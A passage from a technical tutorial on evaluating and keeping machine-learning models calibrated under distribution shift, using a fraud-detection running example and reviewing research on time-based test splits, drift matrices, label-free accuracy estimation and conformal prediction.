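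Training and test data can share some things without leakage. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025) compares ways to test models that predict how widely an item will spread. On one of its datasets, every method scored better with a random split than with a split by date. Yet the paper's date-based test deliberately keeps the same items in the training and test periods, because a deployed model would keep making predictions about items it was trained on. A fraud team can likewise keep returning customers in both periods if most future payments will come from them.

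*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found random cross-validation adequate for typical benchmark data without any structure in time. It searched 1,853 public datasets for time columns and confirmed real timestamps in only 14 non-financial ones. Early rounds of walk-forward testing train on fewer cases, which lowers accuracy even if the data haven't changed. The study therefore also ran a random test with training sets of the same sizes and attributed only the remaining difference to time. A fraud team can do the same to check whether its date-based results are worse because of drift or because of smaller training sets.

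### Which designs predict future error best

Cerqueira and colleagues evaluated 11 test designs on 62 real time series. They used each design to estimate a model's error from the first 70% of a series. Then they trained the model on that whole 70%, measured its actual error on the remaining 30% and compared it with the estimate.

A statistical test classified 31 of the 62 series as stationary. On these, ordinary shuffled cross-validation had the best average rank, followed by repeated hold-out. Repeated hold-out picks random cutoff dates, trains on the stretch before each and tests on the stretch after it. On the 31 non-stationary series, repeated hold-out and a single split by date were the two best designs, and cross-validation was among the worst. Across all the series, cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while date-based designs tended to overestimate it.

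Date-based designs are probably pessimistic because they train on less data than the final model, which is also the cause of the flaw above. Their advantage on non-stationary series is good evidence for choosing a design by the type of data. But Cerqueira and colleagues predicted the next value of a numerical series and assumed that its true value became known at once, without a label delay. They measured the size of errors, not calibration.

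Falessi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *On the Need of Preserving Order of Data*, asked which test design leads to the best choice of model. They used 14 software projects, 12 of them open-source, and nine kinds of model that predict which parts of a program contain defects. They applied each design to every release except the last, picked the model with the highest AUC, and then measured that model's AUC on the last release.

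Walk-forward testing picked a better model than either ten-fold cross-validation or the bootstrap in 12 of the 14 projects. The bootstrap trains on cases drawn at random with replacement and tests on those left out. Walk-forward testing's advantage in AUC over the other two designs was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043 and 0.047), though a sample of 14 projects can't provide much stronger evidence. The share of defective parts changed significantly between the first and second halves of 12 of the projects, with changes ranging from a 75% fall to a 218% rise. That could explain the advantage, although the bootstrap picked a better model than walk-forward testing in the project with the 75% fall.

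All three designs overestimated the models' AUC, walk-forward testing the least. This seems to contradict Cerqueira and colleagues, who found that date-based tests were pessimistic. Two opposing errors probably explain the difference. A walk-forward test underestimates performance because its training sets are smaller, but overestimates it when the final period differs more than earlier ones. With only three to five releases per project, the second error could easily be larger, so a team can't assume that a date-based result is a lower limit on future performance.

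Date-based testing was uncommon in defect prediction. Falessi and colleagues reviewed 51 earlier studies and found that 31 used cross-validation and only six used a design that kept the data in chronological order.

### Malware: a large gap between random and dated tests

By 2018, published classifiers of Android malware had F1 scores of up to 0.99. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) and recall (the share of malware that the classifier flags). *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, of which about 10% were malware. Under ten-fold cross-validation, DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the classifiers were trained on the apps from 2014 and tested on those from 2015 and 2016, DREBIN's score fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's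 to 0.32.

Malware comes in families of near copies, so a random split almost always puts some members of a family in the training set. This is the gang example with real data. The researchers set three conditions for a fair test:

- Every training app is older than every test app.
- The malware and the harmless apps in each test period come from the same dates. Otherwise a classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones.
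- The share of malware in the test matches the share in actual use.

Breaking the third condition can hide a failure almost completely. When the researchers trained MaMaDroid on data with 90% malware, its F1 score was 0.96 on a test set with the same unrealistic mix but 0.30 on one with 10% malware.

They summarise performance over N test months by the area under the monthly curve. With f_k as the score in month k, this is an average in which the first and last months count half:

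$$\text{AUT} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_{N-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}f_N}{N-1}$$

For the F1 score over 24 months, this average was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used the same inputs as DREBIN. In cross-validation, the neural network and DREBIN had seemed about equal, and MaMaDroid had ranked first by the best scores in the original papers. The average doesn't show that DREBIN did better than the neural network in the first few months.

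Even these time-ordered tests were probably too easy. The researchers note that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, yet they trained on all of 2014 and began testing in January 2015, when a company would not have had the final labels for 2014. Their dataset also keeps malware between 8% and 12% in every month, which removes most label shift. This is reasonable for comparing classifiers, but a test of calibration has to let the malware rate vary as it did in reality.

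Retraining doesn't remove the need to test classifiers on data ordered by date. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with regular retraining.

### Tables: how a dated test changes the ranking

Most fraud and credit models use tabular data, and researchers have usually compared such models on random splits of the data. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets from earlier comparisons. After excluding faulty ones, they found 53 that might contain drift, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to split them by date. They therefore assembled eight new datasets from real applications, including data on loan defaults, insurance offers and delivery times.

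To isolate the effect of the split, they made three splits by date and three random splits of the same sizes, then trained four kinds of model on each with 15 random starting points. XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, had a smaller lead over the neural networks on the dated tests than on the random ones, most visibly on six of the datasets. The researchers suggest that tree-based methods may be better at exploiting information that leaks across time in random splits. A model that looks up similar training cases before it predicts also did relatively better on random splits, perhaps because cases in the dated tests have fewer close matches in the training data.

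The rankings shifted but did not reverse. On the benchmark's standard dated splits, XGBoost still ranked 2.9 on average among 18 methods, behind only an ensemble of neural networks at 2.4. A team that had picked XGBoost from a test on randomly split data would have made a decent choice but overestimated its performance. The study measured AUC and squared error, so we can't tell from it which of these models stay calibrated.

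The team must also choose the validation cases that guide training and the calibration cases used to fit any correction. If it reserves the two newest labelled months for them, those cases resemble future payments more closely, but the model's training data end two months earlier. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) compares ways to make this split on the same eight datasets, and *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) notes that there is still no standard procedure. For the fraud model, a reasonable compromise is to fit the correction on the newest labelled months, since it has only a few parameters, and to try both arrangements in a rolling test. The final test cases must come later than both sets.

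### The temporal drift matrix

A rolling test usually measures the period right after each cutoff. A temporal drift matrix measures every model on every period. The team divides its data into K periods, trains a model f_i on all the data up to period i, and fills each cell with that model's performance on the cases D_j of period j:

$$M_{ij} = \text{perf}(f_i, D_j)$$

Cells with j = i show the model's performance on held-out cases from the newest training period, and cells with j > i show its performance on later periods.

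Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, published in July 2026, built such matrices for three collections:

- 37,921 American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013, in 104 yearly periods, where the task was to predict each student's recorded sex
- 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, in 20 half-yearly periods, where the task was to predict the star rating
- arXiv titles and abstracts from 2000 to 2025, in 26 yearly periods, where the task was to assign papers to seven subjects

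About 20 models were trained on each collection, from small plain networks to large pretrained ones with only the final layer trained. Decay is the difference between the average over cells with j = i and the average over cells with j > i. In this table, lower is better for the reviews, which are scored by squared error with equal weight for each star rating.

| Data and measure | Model | Same period | Later periods | Decay |
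|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, accuracy | Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 points |
| Portraits, accuracy | Small plain network | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 points |
| Reviews, squared error | Small recurrent network | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Reviews, squared error | Fixed language model (DeBERTa-v3) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| Abstracts, AUC | Most models | 0.97–0.98 | 0.94–0.95 | About 0.03 |

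On the portraits and reviews, the models that fitted their own period best lost the most accuracy on later data. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to details such as hairstyles, which separate the classes well in one period but not in later ones. They conclude that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust. However, a model that loses more accuracy can still perform better. The large convolutional network lost almost twice as much accuracy as the small plain one but was still 17 points better on later portraits. A team should choose a model by its expected score during the period of use. The rate of decay matters mainly for deciding how long that period can be.

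An average decay can also be misleading about individual years. When trained up to 1944, the large convolutional network fell from 97% to 80% on later portraits. When trained up to 1978, it rose from 86% to 91%, and most other models also improved. Portraits from 1978 were evidently harder to classify than later ones, so the difference between the two scores depends on how hard the years are as well as on the model's age.

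Pretrained models are another source of leakage. Every text model relied on a language model released long after the earliest reviews and abstracts, so a network "trained up to 2005" had indirect access to later vocabulary. This may partly explain why decay on the abstracts was so small. The section on language models discusses this further.

### Filling the matrix with calibration error

The study's matrices contain accuracy, squared error or AUC, none of which isolates calibration. If the team has kept the models' probabilities, it can fill the same cells with calibration error without further training. The ordinary ECE is a bad choice because its bias depends on the number of cases. Holzinger and Colletti tested on 30% of the cases when j = i and on all of them when j > i. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 6.7 points in its own period, with 30 cases per bin, and 3.7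 points (as calculated earlier) in a later period, with 100 per bin, so it would seem to become better calibrated with age.

The debiased squared error described earlier avoids most of this, so the team should compute it for each model in each period and enter the result in the cell.

The team should also keep the signed gap for each band, since the squared error doesn't show whether scores were too high or too low. Here is an example for one type of payment, whose fraud rate was 30%, 31%, 37% and 38% in four successive quarters. Each model gives these payments the rate from its latest training quarter. The cells show the observed rate minus the score, in points:

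| Trained up to | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Quarter 2 | | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Quarter 3 | | | 0 | 1 |

The full matrix shows that almost all of the error appeared between the second and third quarters. Steady drift would have produced the same error for every model of the same age. The team should look for what changed between those quarters, such as a new fraud method or a new way of recording disputes. The error averaged by model age is 2.7 points after one quarter, 7 after two and 8 after three. These averages look like gradual ageing, and a team that relied on them might retrain more often instead.

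With 500 labels in a band, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points, so a single cell is too imprecise to detect small changes. With monthly periods and a two-month label delay, the team could not have had the models tested one or two months after the cutoff in time to use them, so the first usable cell is the one for the third month.

### What past data cannot test

Tests on past data cover only changes that have already happened. They can't show how a model will handle a payment method that doesn't exist yet, whatever cutoff date is chosen. Even two years of monthly tests without a collapse in calibration rule out very little. If each month has the same independent chance of a collapse, 24 tests without one put the 95% upper limit on that chance at 11.7%. At that rate, the chance of at least one collapse in the next year would be 78%.

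The objection doesn't favour random tests, which contain even less change. It is a reason to add stress tests, in which the team alters the data on purpose:

- For label shift, it removes honest payments from the test set until the fraud rate doubles from 10% to 20%.
- For covariate shift, it increases the share of one kind of payment, such as foreign or online purchases, while keeping the fraud rate within each kind.
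- For concept drift, it removes one known type of fraud from the training data and leaves it in the test data, as if thieves had just invented it.
- For faults in the data, it deletes an input or replaces it with last week's value.

Pendlebury and colleagues ran a version of the label-shift test by removing harmless apps from their test data. Recall stayed the same while precision and the F1 score rose, although the classifier had not changed.

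A stress test can show that a model fails under a particular change and how badly, which is enough to reject the model or set a limit on the losses it could cause. It can't show how likely the change is, and it covers only changes the team has thought of. For example, a team can simulate a new type of fraud by removing a known type from old data, but that type is still one that people managed to detect and label.

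Some stress tests are also circular. If the team creates label shift by removing honest payments at random, the odds correction from the previous section will work almost perfectly, because the test was built to satisfy the correction's assumption. This confirms that the arithmetic is right, but not that real fraud waves change the data in the same way. Testing the correction on even one real past wave gives better evidence. Altered datasets also can't reproduce the behavior of thieves who study the model's decisions and adapt.

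### Matching the test to the data

The choice of test depends on which of the four data situations described earlier applies. When the team is unsure whether its data are stable, it can run a random test and a dated test with training sets of equal size. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, it should rely on the dated test. The company cannot observe the outcomes of blocked payments under any test design, so even the best test of the fraud model covers only payments that the company let through.

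| Situation | Main test | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, many labels | Random hold-out, with separate calibration and test cases | One split by date, to check that the data really are stable |
| Stable, few labels | Cross-validation, in blocks if neighbouring cases are related | A margin of error, and evidence that the process producing the data has not changed |
| Changing, prompt labels | Prequential or rolling-origin testing, with the window the team will use | A drift matrix of calibration error, to see how long a model lasts |
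| Changing, late or missing labels | Rolling-origin testing, with a gap as long as the label delay | Stress tests, and a range of results for cases that never get labels |

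## Checking calibration before labels arrive

While the fraud team waits for labels, it can use the inputs and scores of the latest payments to estimate how well the model is doing now. Several methods do this, but each assumes something about how the data have changed, and the team can't confirm that assumption from the inputs and scores alone.

### Why inputs and scores are not enough

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no such method works for every kind of shift. Old labelled data and new inputs determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new data only if they also determine how likely each label is for every new input, which requires an assumption about the shift.

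Suppose model B from the first section has one input, whether a payment is domestic or foreign. It scores domestic payments at 0.05 and foreign ones at 0.30, and it was calibrated on past data in which 20% of payments were foreign. In June the company lets through 9,000 payments, and 24.4% of them are foreign. Customers may be travelling more, with each kind of payment as risky as before, which is covariate shift. Or a gang using its old methods may have doubled the fraud rate from 10% to 20%, which is label shift. That would also raise the foreign share to 24.4%, because frauds are foreign more often than honest payments are.

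| June payments | Number | Frauds if customers travel more | Frauds if the gang is busier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic, scored 0.05 | 6,800 | 340 (5%) | 720 (11%) |
| Foreign, scored 0.30 | 2,200 | 660 (30%) | 1,080 (49%) |
| All | 9,000 | 1,000 (11%) | 1,800 (20%) |

The ECE is 0 if customers are travelling more and 0.09 if the gang is busier. The inputs and scores are identical in both cases, so any method that relies only on them gives the same answer, which must be wrong by at least 4.4 percentage points in one case. More unlabelled payments don't help, because both explanations fit any number of them. If concept drift is also possible, each kind of payment could have any fraud rate, and the ECE could be anything from 0 to 0.89.

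*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise notes that the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data, so the team has to judge it from what it knows about how the data arise. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) repeats a rule of thumb from earlier work. Label shift suits problems in which the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift suits problems in which the inputs cause the label. Fraud fits label shift when a gang becomes busier, but holidays also change what honest customers buy.

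### Reweighting old labels under covariate shift

If the team is willing to assume covariate shift, it can reweight its old labelled cases until their inputs match the new mix. This is importance weighting. An old case with input x gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

and the team computes the fraud rate or calibration gap from the weighted cases. Take the earlier example of 500 payments scored at 0.30, half of them shop purchases with 25 frauds and half online purchases with 125. If the new mix is 20% shop and 80% online, the weights are 0.4 and 1.6, and the estimated fraud rate is

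$$\frac{0.4\times 25 + 1.6\times 125}{500} = 0.42$$

The team can therefore correct the 12-point error as soon as the mix changes, two months before the labels would reveal it.

Unequal weights make the labels less informative. A set of weighted labels provides about as much information as (Σw)²/Σw² equally weighted ones, which is 368 instead of 500 in this example. If online purchases had instead risen from 2% to 50% of the band, the ten online payments among the 500 old labels would each have a weight of 25, and the whole set would be equivalent to only 39 equally weighted labels.

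The weights are hard to estimate when there are dozens of inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) mentions the option of weighting a few slices of the data that capture the shifts relevant to the model's errors. But it points out that these methods usually assume the relation between label and input hasn't changed. For June, importance weighting gives a fraud rate of 11%, which is badly wrong if the gang is responsible.

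### Estimating the fraud rate and calibration error under label shift

Under label shift, the team needs only the new fraud rate to apply the odds correction. Lipton and colleagues estimate this rate from a confusion matrix, a table of how often each predicted label occurs with each true label.

Suppose a rule flags every payment scored at 0.30. In the old data, it flagged 60% of frauds and 15.6% of honest payments. Label shift leaves both percentages unchanged. If f and h are these two shares, s is the share of new payments that the rule flags and π′ is the new fraud rate, then s = π′f + (1 − π′)h, so

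$$\pi' = \frac{s-h}{f-h} = \frac{0.244-0.156}{0.600-0.156} \approx 0.20$$

With more than two labels, the same reasoning gives a set of linear equations. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) writes the solution as the inverse of the confusion matrix times the rates of the predicted labels.

The method works even when the scores are badly calibrated. Besides label shift, it requires that every label in the new data also occurred in the old data, and that the rule flags frauds and honest payments at different rates. If the two rates are close, the denominator is small, which magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 labeled old payments, 100 of them frauds, the estimate of 20% has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. Most of that error comes from the old labels, so unlimited new payments would reduce it only to 3.1.

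Sometimes the result shows that the label shift assumption is false. If only 10% of June's payments were foreign, the formula would give a fraud rate of −12.5%, which is impossible. But a plausible result doesn't confirm label shift. If customers were merely travelling more, the formula would still give 20%, although the true rate would be 11%.

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, go on to estimate the calibration error itself. For each band of scores, their method in effect computes

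$$\hat r_b = \frac{(\pi'/\pi)\,a_b}{s_b}$$

where π is the old fraud rate, a_b is the share of all old payments that were frauds in band b, and s_b is the share of new payments in that band. For the foreign payments, this is 2 × 0.06/0.244, or 0.49. The domestic ones come out at 0.11, and comparing both rates with the scores gives an ECE of 0.09.

They tested the estimator on wildlife photographs and Amazon reviews with eight models. In every case, the estimate was closer than the pre-shift error to the true calibration error on the new data. For example, the error of RoBERTa, one of the review models, rose from 0.92 to 2.27 on their scale, and the estimate was 2.02. However, they created the shift by resampling the test data by label, which guaranteed that the label-shift assumption held. Even so, the estimates were less accurate with 1,000 cases than with 10,000, and also when one class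 was very rare in the training data.

### Estimates based on the model's own confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence in its top answer. Model B's top answer is always "honest", with a confidence of 0.95 for domestic payments and 0.70 for foreign ones. Its average confidence in June is 88.9%. This equals its accuracy if customers are travelling more, but if the gang is busier, its accuracy is only 80%.

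Average confidence equals accuracy when the model is calibrated on the new data, but whether it is calibrated is what the team wants to find out. If the team used average confidence as its estimate of accuracy, it would be comparing average confidence with itself and would always find a gap of zero.

Agreement between models has the same problem, though less obviously. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) trains two networks in the same way with different random choices, then estimates their error rate from how often they disagree. This works if each network's answers vary as much as the true labels do. Suppose 10% of some type of payment is fraudulent and each network independently labels a random 10% as fraud. The networks disagree on 18% of the payments, and each is wrong on 18%. But if both networks classify a new kind of fraud as legitimate, they agree and are both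 wrong, so the estimate misses those errors.

One way to estimate error without labels is to measure how often two trained networks disagree. On CIFAR-100, networks trained on different data disagreed on about 70% of images and were wrong on 68%. When the networks differed only in their random starting point, they disagreed on 59% and were still wrong on 68%. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, show that the expected disagreement is the error rate predicted by the models' combined probabilities. It matches the true error rate if those probabilities are calibrated in a suitable sense, but checking this on new data requires labels. They call the approach circular, and also found that ensembles become less calibrated as their members disagree more, which is when a warning would be most useful.

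Garg and colleagues propose a method called average thresholded confidence, which estimates the error rate on new data without assuming that the model's confidences are accurate. Suppose a team's model is wrong on 8% of old test cases. The team finds the confidence level below which 8% of those cases fall, say 0.62. If 15% of new cases have a confidence below 0.62, the team estimates an error rate of 15%. The method assumes that the same cutoff remains right after the shift, which Garg and colleagues prove only for a simple artificial problem.

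The comparison covered many datasets and applied the methods after temperature scaling on old data. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. Importance weighting here used only the model's confidence.

| New data | Average confidence | Importance weighting | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected images | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
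| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.8 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, kinds seen in training | 10.5 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

Thresholded confidence was the most accurate method in every row, but its error almost tripled when the new data contained kinds of plant or animal that the model had never seen. A new fraud method is the same kind of change. Thresholded confidence also estimates only accuracy. Comparing that estimate with the model's average confidence shows whether the model is too confident overall, but not which scores are wrong.

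*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) also found that average confidence was sensitive to changes in the mix of predicted labels. An estimate based on optimal transport, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match another, was less sensitive. Most of its errors were below 10 points. But it uses the training data's label frequencies as its reference, and in a fraud wave, new data would have different frequencies.

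### Deciding whether a model suits new data

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, try to answer a narrower question, which is whether accuracy has fallen by more than a margin m. Their procedure has three steps:

1. On old labelled cases, fit a logistic regression that predicts whether the model is right from signals such as its highest probability.
2. Average these predicted chances of being right over old test cases, and again over the new cases.
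3. Run a statistical test of the hypothesis that the new average is lower by more than m. If the test rejects it, call the model suitable. Otherwise, call the result inconclusive.

With a small sample, the filter therefore returns "inconclusive" instead of approving the model. In nearly 29,000 trials on satellite images with m = 0, it never approved a model whose accuracy had fallen by more than three points. The trials reused the same three trained models and 46 batches of images, so they are weaker evidence than that many independent trials would be.

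With a margin of three points, the filter would approve model B on the June payments even if the gang has reduced the model's accuracy to 80%, because the average chance of being right falls only from 90% to 88.9%. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that they can't limit the rate of false approvals without knowing how miscalibrated the logistic regression is on the new data. They recommend regularly labelling a small sample to find out. If the sample shows that the regression is right on old data but overstates accuracy on new data by two points, the margin is reduced from three points to one.

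They designed the filter for covariate shift and assume that nobody manipulates the data. Thieves who imitate ordinary purchases break that assumption.

### Prediction sets without new labels

Split conformal prediction sets its cutoff from the nonconformity scores of old cases, so coverage falls if new cases have higher scores. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, use the fact that even an unlabelled case has a limited set of possible scores. For example, a payment with a fraud probability of 0.30 has a score of 0.30 if it is honest and 0.70 if it is fraudulent. Taking the lowest possible score for every new case, and then the highest, gives two distributions with the true one between them. Correia and Louizos use these two distributions to derive an upper bound on the loss of coverage, averaged over all target levels, and reweight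 the old cases to minimize the bound.

The method was tested on wildlife photographs (iWildCam) and distorted ImageNet photographs, with 300 labelled old images and 300 unlabelled new ones. The table gives coverage for a 90% target, with the average number of labels per prediction set in brackets.

| New data | Old cutoff | Reweighted, no new labels | Cutoff from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 80% (24) | 88% (46) | 90% (52) |
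| ImageNet, mild distortion | 79% (3) | 95% (29) | 90% (11) |
| ImageNet, severe distortion | 30% (3) | 84% (266) | 90% (339) |

These results come from a variant that replaces the lowest scores with those of labels drawn from the model's probabilities, and the highest with those of labels drawn at random. It achieved higher coverage than the original, but the two score distributions may not enclose the true one. Correia and Louizos warn that the bounds can be loose and that reweighting can make coverage worse when the data have barely changed. Under severe distortion, a user who gets a set of 266 labels out of 1,000 mainly learns that the model can no longer classify the image.

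Pseudo-calibration treats the model's top answers on new data as if they were the true labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) explains that this usually gives too little coverage because the top answer always has the lowest nonconformity score, so the cutoff is too low. The paper proves that coverage falls short of its target by no more than the model's loss on old data plus a term that grows with the shift. The proof assumes that each label stays as common as before and that the inputs typical of each label move only a limited distance.

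With a target of 80%, pseudo-calibration covered only 42% of mildly distorted CIFAR-100 images. Siahkali and colleagues then raised the cutoff by replacing the model's top answer with a random label wherever the model was uncertain. Coverage rose to 93% with an average of 15 labels per set, while a cutoff based on true labels reached 80% with six. On heavily distorted handwritten digits, the modified method covered only 53%.

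### Auditing a random sample

Alternatively, the team can collect some labels by picking 200 of June's payments at random and asking the cardholders by phone whether they made them. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, the estimated error rate has a 95% margin of error of about 3.0 percentage points. This method needs no assumption about the shift, because the sample comes from the new data.

In the June example, the team would expect 22 frauds among the 200 audited payments if customers are travelling more and 40 if the gang is busier. If the team blamed the gang whenever it found more than 30 frauds, it would be wrong in fewer than one audit in 20. When the true fraud rate is 20%, the audit estimates that rate with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. The confusion matrix estimate had a larger standard error, 3.3 points, even though it used all 9,000 payments and label shift was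 guaranteed.

An audit this small can't check every band of scores. Even if all 200 payments came from the band near 0.30, the margin of error would be 6.4 percentage points. Rare errors are also hard to measure, because an audit of 200 cases that finds no errors shows only that the error rate is probably below 1.5%.

If some cardholders don't answer, estimating the fraud rate may again require assumptions. Suppose 180 of 200 sampled cardholders answer and nine report fraud. The rate among those who answered is 5%, but the rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 4.5% to 14.5%, depending on how many of the other 20 had fraud.

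A team can also combine an audit with the scores of unlabelled payments, an approach called prediction-powered inference. The team averages the scores of all new payments, then adds the average of label minus score in the audit. This corrects for error in the average score, and when the scores are good, the estimate is more precise than one from the audit alone. Model B is a weak predictor, so on its original data this approach would reduce the number of labels needed by only about 11%. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) adds that if the labelled and unlabelled cases have different mixes of inputs, the analyst must decide which population the estimate should describe and correct for the difference.

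An audit is the better choice when people can supply labels within days and a wrong assumption would do serious damage. It is especially useful against thieves, who have a reason to break whatever assumption the team makes. Label-free estimates are more useful when outcomes take years to appear, as with loans, or when the team has good evidence about what caused the change. For example, a lender that has just opened branches in a new region can reweight its old loans to match the new applicants if it has already lent to similar people elsewhere. A clinic in an epidemic can estimate the new rate of disease from its model's confusion matrix if the symptoms haven't changed.

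Label-free estimates also take almost no effort to repeat, so the fraud team can compute them daily and bring the next audit forward if they change. The team shouldn't skip an audit just because the estimates are steady. Model B's average confidence fell by only 1.1 points in June, and it would have fallen by the same amount even if the gang had doubled the fraud rate.

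## Keeping predictions calibrated as labels arrive

June's labels arrive at the end of August, which is too late to correct June's scores but in time for September's. Several methods use new labels to adjust a model's prediction sets or probabilities without retraining it. Some have guarantees that hold however the data change, but these guarantees are weaker than they seem.

### Giving old labels less weight

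Split conformal prediction sets its cutoff from the nonconformity scores of past cases and counts every case equally. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) instead gives each past case i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. The new case gets a weight of 1 and an infinitely high score. For 90% coverage, the cutoff is the lowest score such that the cases at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

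Barber and colleagues prove that, for a target of 1 − α,

$$\text{coverage} \ge 1-\alpha-\frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i}$$

Here d_i measures how much swapping case i with the new case would change the distribution of the whole sequence. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the cases are independent, d_i is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

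Suppose the fraud rate among payments scored near 0.30 rises by one percentage point a month and nothing else about them changes. The distributions of payments made k months apart then differ by 0.01k. In March, the newest complete labels are from December, so a year of labels is three to fourteen months old, or 8.5 months on average. With equal weights, coverage can fall by at most 2 × 0.085, or 17 percentage points. The table compares this bound with the bounds for two other sets of weights. Its last three columns are in percentage points.

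| Weights | Equivalent number of labels | Chance variation in coverage | Maximum loss | Maximum loss without the label delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for twelve months | 6,000 | 0.4 | 17 | 13 |
| Halved for each month of age | 1,500 | 0.8 | 8 | 4 |
| Newest month only | 500 | 1.3 | 6 | 2 |

The newest labels are three months old, so the maximum loss is at least 6 points unless the past cases have almost no weight. If every weight is zero, the bound guarantees full coverage, but only because the prediction set then contains every possible answer.

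Coverage usually falls by less than the bound. With thousands of labels, chance hardly affects the cutoff, and coverage can't fall by much more than the average distance, which is half the bound. Coverage can rise if the model's errors shrink over time. A tighter version of the bound depends only on changes in the nonconformity scores, so a change in an input that the model ignores doesn't lower coverage.

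If the cases are exchangeable, all the distances are zero, so the weights make the cutoff noisier but don't reduce the guaranteed coverage. Unlike importance weights, these weights can be used without knowing what kind of shift has occurred. But they rely on recent cases resembling new ones, and right after a sudden change, recent cases don't. If each case counts 1% less than the one after it, coverage could be up to 37 percentage points too low 100 cases after the change, and up to 5 points too low after 300.

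Barber and colleagues tested weights of this kind on Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1999, predicting how much power flowed between two states. With a 90% target, the unweighted method covered 85.2% of the true values, while the weighted method covered 89.0% with intervals 7% wider. Also giving recent data more weight when fitting the forecasting model brought coverage to 89.3%, with narrower intervals than the unweighted method. After they shuffled the data, all three methods covered between 89.9% and 90.8%, so the shortfall came from the order of the cases. Each outcome was available before the next prediction, which is not true of fraud labels.

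### Adaptive conformal inference

Weighting relies on an assumption about how fast the data change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust the prediction sets as each label arrives, based on whether the latest set contained it.

Suppose the fraud team forecasts each day's total fraud losses and wants an interval that contains the true figure on 90% of days, so α = 0.10. For now, suppose also that the true figure is known by the next morning. The team keeps a working miss rate α_t, which starts at 0.10, and sets the width of the interval from the 1 − α_t quantile of past forecast errors. Then it updates the rate:

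$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where err_t is 1 if the true figure fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the working rate, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it slightly. With γ = 0.005 and 500 past errors, five days might go as follows:

| Day | Working rate | Cutoff among the 500 past errors | Result | Change | Next rate |
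|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 450th smallest | Hit | +0.0005 | 0.1005 |
| 2 | 0.1005 | 450th | Miss | −0.0045 | 0.0960 |
| 3 | 0.0960 | 452nd | Miss | −0.0045 | 0.0915 |
| 4 | 0.0915 | 455th | Hit | +0.0005 | 0.0920 |
| 5 | 0.0920 | 454th | Hit | +0.0005 | 0.0925 |

One miss cancels nine hits, so the working rate stays level only if the intervals miss on 10% of days.

The first of two steps in proving long-run coverage is to show that the working rate stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If the rate falls below 0, the method outputs an unlimited interval, which always contains the true figure, so the next update raises the rate. If the rate goes above 1, the method outputs an empty interval, which always misses, so the next update lowers it. No update changes the rate by more than γ, so the rate can't go more than γ below 0 or above 1.

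Second, adding up T updates gives

$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

The left side is bounded, so the sum of the differences can't keep growing. Rearranging gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

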